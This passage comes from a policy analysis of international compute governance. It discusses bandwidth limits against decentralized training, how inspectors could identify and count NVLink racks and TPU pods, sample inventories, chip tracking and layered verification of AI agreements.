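*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that low-communication training undermines the idea of limiting outside links, because Google DeepMind's methods need about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. O'Gara and colleagues also expect progress in decentralized training to weaken limits on cluster size more than it would weaken chip licenses or location checks.

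Newer results support the concern. *Agora* (2026) describes a system for training language models over the internet, with the model's layers divided among participants. During the busiest part of one run, a typical participant spent 276 milliseconds computing and 139 milliseconds waiting for data per microbatch, so computing speed limited training more than the network did.

But nearly all this evidence comes from links much faster than 1 Mbit/s. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a survey, puts the bandwidth for decentralized training at under 10 Gbit/s, compared with over 400 Gbit/s in ordinary clusters. 10 Gbit/s is 10,000 times the proposed limit. Google's test across four US regions used 2 to 5 Gbit/s. That result counts against a limit of 1 GB/s (8 Gbit/s) but has little bearing on a limit of 1 Mbit/s. At 1 Mbit/s, sending one set of 4-bit updates for a trillion-parameter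 model would take 46 days.

Scher and Thiergart also allowed for a larger reduction in traffic than large runs have achieved so far. They got their 10,000-fold figure by multiplying two separate results, one from training small models with infrequent exchanges and one from compressing updates while fine-tuning an existing model. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo reduces traffic about 100-fold with 4-bit numbers, and INTELLECT-1's method reduced it about 200-fold. With a 100-fold reduction, the limit would slow training about 10,000-fold.

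Slower links also force a choice between speed and quality. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports on training a 1.5-billion-parameter model over low-bandwidth connections. An extra exchange between participants kept their copies of the model closer together and improved learning, but utilization fell because chips had to wait for the exchange. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), limited memory also makes training on small groups of chips inefficient, because developers must either choose a smaller model or split it between groups. This matters less for a pod of 128 GB300s, which has about 37 terabytes of memory.

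Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem for the proposal. The limit works by separating training from inference, but most of the compute used to train INTELLECT-2 went into generating answers, which is inference. Scher and Thiergart concede that the limit might not slow training much if most of the work is generating text for a model to learn from. The pods generating the text would still need new weights, though, and could receive a large model's weights only during the high-speed windows.

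### Costs to ordinary users, and tampering

Text services could work almost normally behind a well-chosen limit, but images and video could not. Under such a limit, a one-megabyte picture would take eight seconds to cross the outside link of a 128-chip pod. Scher and Thiergart suggest that many pods could handle only text, while others handled images under closer supervision. Scientists who use the same chips for climate models or other large simulations would also need exemptions. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody has published an analysis of which bandwidth limits would stop the largest training runs but allow legitimate supercomputing.

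Limits in network equipment are also easy to reverse. This would help if governments later decided that larger runs were safe, but it would also mean that a country that left the agreement could quickly reconnect its pods. Limits built into chips would last longer but take years to introduce.

An operator with physical control of the equipment might also try to bypass the limits secretly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a related system, in which a secure processor attached to each AI chip enforces agreed rules. It recommends protecting that system with a registry of chips, random inspections and cameras that show the hardware without revealing what it computes. The think tank CNAS (2024) suggests that devices on which tampering leaves lasting signs may be secure enough if inspectors can visit occasionally.

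Random checks work best against large violations. If n devices have been altered and inspectors examine a share p of all devices, the chance of finding at least one altered device is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Repeating Grok 4's training in 100 days would take about 450 pods of 128 GB300s. If an operator had to alter equipment in every pod, and each pod had an independent 1 percent chance of being inspected, inspectors who could recognize the alteration would have about a 99 percent chance of finding the violation. If altering five pods were enough, their chance would be only about 5 percent.

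## Can inspectors identify and count these domains?

Inspectors with access to a data center could identify most fast-interconnect domains from the cabling. An NVL72 rack is easy to identify because its fast links stay inside the cabinet. A TPU pod takes more work because its boundary depends on where thousands of optical fibers lead. The operator's software can quickly list the members of each domain, but a dishonest operator could alter the list. Even a correct count of domains is a poor measure of computing power, since one domain may have 8 chips and another 9,600.

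### What to check in one rack

An inspector who opens a full GB300 NVL72 can count 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs, and nine switch trays. The fast links between the trays run through a spine of cable cartridges at the back of the rack. Nvidia's *MNNVL User Guide* calls this spine a passive backplane. Without it, the compute trays would be 18 separate machines that could reach each other only over the scale-out network.

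According to Nvidia's partition guide for the GB200 version of the rack (2025), the chassis serial number is stored in a memory chip on a cable cartridge. It therefore identifies the spine and not the trays. Every GPU also has a 64-bit identifier set at the factory, and every slot has a fixed number. A record of the domain can combine the chassis serial number with the identifiers of the four GPUs in each slot.

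| Part | What to check | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Compute trays | 18 trays, and the GPU identifiers in a random few | Missing or swapped chips |
| Switch trays | Nine trays, with no cables to another rack's switch trays | A domain that spans racks |
| Cable spine | Chassis serial number, and a seal | A replaced or altered spine |
| Network cards | Number and speed of the cards, and where their fibers lead | Outside bandwidth, and possible partners for training |
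| Power | Up to about 140 kilowatts | Hardware missing from the declaration |
| Cooling | Flow and temperature of the liquid | A false power reading |

A seal on the spine would rarely interfere with repairs, because technicians can replace a compute tray without touching the spine. Work on the spine interrupts all 72 GPUs, so operators already have a reason to avoid it.

Power draw is only a rough check. A rack that draws 140 kilowatts uses a little under 8 kilowatts per compute tray, including a share of the switches' power. One hidden tray would raise the total by about 6 percent, and ordinary changes in workload can easily mask that. Neither power nor cooling shows how the chips are connected.

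### The identifier that GPUs in a domain share

All GPUs in an NVL72 rack share a cluster UUID, which identifies their NVLink domain, according to Nvidia's *Running AI Workloads on Rack-Scale Supercomputers*. Nvidia's engineers used an identifier of this kind to keep Nemotron 3 Ultra's expert groups inside racks. A standard command on any compute tray displays the cluster UUID, along with the chassis serial number and slot. If an operator runs the command on every tray of 100 racks and sorts the results, there should be 100 different UUIDs with up to 72 GPUs each.

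By itself, such a list is weak evidence. The operator controls the software that produces it and could edit the output. The operator may also be able to choose the UUID, because Nvidia's guide lists a missing UUID as one reason a system can be left waiting for user configuration. Even if the operator reports honestly, a list of 100 racks could omit a 101st that is switched off or that nobody queried.

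A speed test would be harder to fake. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashBoot*, copied data between GPUs in different trays of a GB300 rack at about 825 GB/s. The scale-out network gives each GPU 100 GB/s, or at most 400 GB/s if one GPU uses all four of its tray's network connections. If an inspector sends fresh random data between two GPUs, times it with a trusted clock and gets close to 825 GB/s, the GPUs almost certainly share a domain. A slow result is inconclusive, because the operator can block the fast links in software.

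A signature from inside the chip would also make the operator's list more credible. Baker and colleagues describe chips that start only with approved system software and sign their reports with a key the operator can't read. But they doubt that current security features would withstand an attack by a state. By Intel's count, researchers in 2024 found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable security features of Intel and AMD processors.

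### Partitions, spare trays and paired racks

Operators can divide a rack into partitions, groups of GPUs that can use NVLink only among themselves. A rack starts as a single partition, according to Nvidia's *High-Speed Fabric Management*, but an operator who serves several customers may want more. According to the guide for the GB200, setting up a partition takes a few seconds, and a 72-GPU domain can have up to 72 partitions with at least one GPU each. Nvidia also lists default and user-defined partitions as options for the GB300.

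When an operator divides a rack into partitions, the cluster UUID stays the same and a separate number, the clique ID, identifies each partition. An inventory should count UUIDs, because counting clique IDs could turn one rack into 72 entries, and the operator could merge the partitions again after the inspector leaves. The only obstacle to repartitioning is that it disrupts running jobs, as Nvidia's *NVLink Partition Management* warns.

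Partitions can also leak. Each CPU in these racks serves two GPUs, and if the operator turns on a certain setting, both can use part of the CPU's memory, even if they belong to different partitions. Nvidia recommends keeping such pairs in the same partition. This helps a cloud company protect its customers, but it doesn't stop an operator who wants the leak.

Working racks often have fewer than 72 GPUs. Zhu and colleagues say their racks have about 17 compute trays, and the sample output in Nvidia's guide shows a partition of 64 GPUs, or 16 trays' worth. Under the guide's procedure, administrators move a failed tray to an "out for repair" partition before a technician removes it.

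If 100 racks each have one empty slot, together they are missing 400 GPUs. That is about 1,000 H100-equivalents, enough to fill five more racks. An inventory must therefore record where the missing trays are. It must also include spare trays on a shelf, as chips outside any domain. Each GB300 tray is worth about 10 H100-equivalents, so two spares would exceed the draft superintelligence treaty's threshold of 16.

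An operator could also replace a working tray with a dead one. Every slot would look full, and inspectors could detect the swap only from the GPU identifiers. But a list of identifiers without slots would not show that an operator had moved trays from one rack to another. An inventory therefore needs both slots and GPU identifiers, although Nvidia's software lets administrators define a partition by either.

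Some domains span more than one rack. Nvidia's *NVLink Partitioning* mentions domains made of two NVL36 racks with 36 GPUs each. An inspector can recognize such a pair by the cables between the two racks' switch trays. The cables follow a strict pattern, in which the second switch tray of one rack connects only to that of the other. If someone wires them differently, the management software marks the partitions as unhealthy and will not create new ones.

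Nvidia does not support connecting the GPU boards of standard H100 servers to one another by NVLink, so four of these servers in one rack are four separate domains.

### Finding the edge of a TPU pod

A TPU rack looks much the same whichever pod it belongs to. *TPU Rack Overview* (Makhija, 2025) describes the racks of Ironwood, the generation before TPU 8t. Each rack holds a block of 64 chips with 96 optical fibers leading out, as in TPU v4. In Ironwood, the fibers leave through patch panels. Inside the block, 80 copper cables and 64 circuit-board traces connect the chips. The optical switches and the cooling equipment are in separate racks. A full Ironwood pod has 9,216 chips, so it needs 144 TPU racks.

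The floor plan gives clues about where a pod ends, but it is not conclusive. Jouppi and Swing (2023) describe TPU v4 pods as 64 racks in eight groups of eight, with one cooling unit per group. A cluster could contain up to eight pods. An inspector in a full cluster would see 512 nearly identical racks and have to follow the fibers to tell the pods apart.

*Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 64 racks of a TPU v4 pod have 6,144 optical links to 48 switches, or 128 links per switch. If the links are evenly spread, each switch has two links to every rack. An inspector could then find all 64 racks by tracing the fibers from one switch, and check the result by tracing those from a second.

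Inspectors can determine a pod's potential size from its fibers, and that is the size to record. The mirrors in the switches determine only how the pod is currently divided into slices, and Zu and colleagues report that these mirrors can move within milliseconds.

An operator could also change the potential size by moving fibers. Makhija's slides show fiber bundles installed in advance, with spare lengths coiled up. Reconnecting a rack to another pod's switches would take manual work at the panels or switches, so seals and cameras there could help inspectors detect it.

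Google keeps a database of the racks, switches and cables in each pod, which its scheduling software uses as the authoritative description. A copy would make a useful declaration, like the operator's running record for a nuclear material balance area. But like Nvidia's UUIDs, it comes from the operator, so inspectors would have to compare it with the actual fibers.

### A sample inventory

Suppose an operator declares 100 GB300 NVL72 racks, one TPU 8t superpod and 50 servers with eight H100s each. The table gives outside bandwidth in one direction, assuming 800 Gbit/s for each GB300 GPU and 400 Gbit/s for each of the other chips.

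| Hardware | Domains | Chips | H100-equivalents | Outside bandwidth per domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 racks | 100 | 7,200 | about 18,000 | 57.6 Tbit/s |
| TPU 8t superpod | 1 | 9,600 | 14,000 to 30,500 | 3,840 Tbit/s |
| 8-GPU H100 servers | 50 | 400 | 400 | 3.2 Tbit/s |
| Total | 151 | 17,200 | 32,400 to 48,900 | – |

The fifty old servers make up a third of the domains but only about 1 percent of the computing power. The superpod, the largest machine on the site, is a single domain with 43 to 62 percent. An inspector who spent equal time on each domain would spend fifty times as long on the old servers as on the superpod.

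Adding the number of chips to the inventory helps, but each entry also needs the chip type. If the operator replaced the GB300 racks with Vera Rubin racks, the inventory would still show 100 domains and 7,200 chips, while those racks' computing power would rise from 18,000 to about 29,000 H100-equivalents. The chip type also lets an inspector calculate the speed at a different precision, if the manufacturer publishes it. Google has not published a 16-bit figure for TPU 8t, which leaves a gap of 16,500 H100-equivalents in the total, nearly as much as the 100 GB300 racks provide.

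Counting partitions would make the inventory meaningless. If the operator divided each rack into 18 partitions and the superpod into 150 slices of 64 chips, the same hardware would appear as 2,000 entries.

The bandwidth of each rack's outside links determines whether an inspector can add the entries together. One GB300 rack would need more than four years for a training run of 10^25 operations at 40 percent utilization. All 100 racks together could finish in 16 days if utilization held up, and 57.6 Tbit/s of outside bandwidth per rack is ample for that. If each rack had only a 1 Mbit/s outside link, an inspector could judge it separately. Each entry also has to name the network the links connect to, because fast links to a storage system don't help a rack train with its neighbors unless the neighbors can use the same network.

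### Tracking chips or inspecting buildings

An inventory covers only what the operator declares. To find undeclared hardware, inspectors can track chips from the factory or look for buildings that might contain them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend doing both but expect tracking chips to be more reliable.

Their main reason is that a state could hide the buildings. If developers can train one model at many sites, a state could divide 100,000 H100s among 20 data centers with 5,000 each. Even if this made the run 30 percent more expensive, a determined government could afford it. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. According to a 2023 estimate, about 500 data centers worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so a 6-megawatt site would not stand out.

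Newer hardware strengthens this argument. At 140 kilowatts per rack, 6 megawatts can supply about 43 GB300 racks, or 7,700 H100-equivalents. The racks' liquid cooling might reveal a site, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could disguise it.

They also argue that searching for data centers is too broad. When they wrote in 2024, AI accounted for less than a fifth of data-center power use. That share has probably grown, but inspectors would still visit many buildings without AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. Inside each building, the inspectors would look for AI chips anyway. Fewer than 20 fabrication plants make these chips, and monitors could record them there before they spread.

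Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, but they concede that chips already in buyers' hands would be a challenge. A state could have bought thousands before registration began. A register of individual chips also doesn't show which ones can train a model together.

A record of domains would add that information and make the checks easier to organize. The 7,200 GPUs in the sample inventory would be listed as 100 racks with numbered slots. Suppose the operator has secretly replaced one working tray with a dead one in each of 20 racks, diverting 80 GPUs, or about 200 H100-equivalents. An inspector who checked every GPU identifier in ten randomly chosen racks would have about a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of the 20 altered racks. This works only if someone recorded the identifiers before the swap,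 ideally at the factory.

Inspecting whole facilities can help find hardware that checks on declared racks would miss. Baker and colleagues point out that a hidden cluster could be inside a known data center and share the declared machines' power, cooling and staff. Nuclear inspectors address a similar problem by comparing a plant with its design, sometimes during construction, to check for hidden rooms or pipes. Data center inspectors could check rooms, power lines and fiber in the same way.

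Inspectors could compare the building with a record of its domains. For the 100 racks, they should find 1,800 compute trays, 900 switch trays and up to 14 megawatts of power use. They would need an explanation for any fiber that leads to equipment outside the record. But the record wouldn't help them find a separate secret site. Baker and colleagues doubt that inspections would reliably find one that is underwater or otherwise well hidden, so they treat inspections as a supplement to other methods.

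### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers for verifying compliance with an agreement on large-scale AI. Ideally, each layer alone could detect every kind of violation: false reports, forbidden work that the operator openly declares, hidden work on known chips, and hidden chips. A violator would then have to defeat all the layers in use to escape detection.

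| Layer | How it would work | What a record of domains would add | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign reports of what they computed | A list of chips that should report | Parts exist, full version proposed |
| Network taps | Devices copy data sent between chips and compare it with declared work | A map of links that leave each domain | Proposed |
| Physical sensors | Power and other readings show whether chips did more than declared | Expected power for each rack or pod | Meters exist, method proposed |
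| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | A declaration that staff can compare with what they see | Used in other fields |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions in what staff say | Specific questions about racks and cables | Used in other fields |
| National intelligence | States use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | A declaration to test against secret information | In use by states |

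The edge of a domain matters most for network taps. The 100 racks in the sample inventory contain 129,600 NVLink connections but only 7,200 GPU connections to the scale-out network. Tapping the NVLink connections would require redesigning advanced proprietary hardware. Taps between racks would be easier to add but would miss all the traffic within each domain. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest combining these taps with a check that repeats parts of the declared computation, as in the proposal for recording a data center's outside traffic.

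Sensors involve a similar trade-off. Using one per chip would give the smallest measurement errors but could require millions of sensors. Using one per rack would be much cheaper, with only 100 needed for the GB300s at the sample site, but more undeclared computing could go undetected within the larger margin of error.

The layers that depend on people need the least new technology. They work best when many people know about a project, and the published list of contributors to Google's first Gemini models has 1,254 names. Baker and colleagues warn that this protection could weaken as AI takes over engineering work. But construction workers and technicians would still see the racks, and a technician could notice that a row of cabinets was missing from the declaration without understanding the training run.

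Operators already use many of the tools for identifying domains. Nvidia's customers use cluster UUIDs to place jobs, Google's software tracks cabling to run its pods, and data centers commonly have security cameras. But operators use these tools to manage their own machines, which is much easier than convincing a suspicious foreign government. The UK AI Security Institute came closer to that problem in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The pilot used chip security features to run confidential safety evaluations of a model, but it did not check an inventory of chips.

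Scher and Thiergart say physical inspections could start immediately if governments allowed them. Inspectors would need little new technology to count trays, read identifiers, trace fibers and install cameras. Network taps, sensor-based accounting and signed reports from chips still need research and testing against skilled attackers. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of these problems were receiving little or no work. Grants for research on secure devices attached to AI chips, one of the main approaches, totaled $4.1 million in 2024, about the price of 140 H100s at the time.
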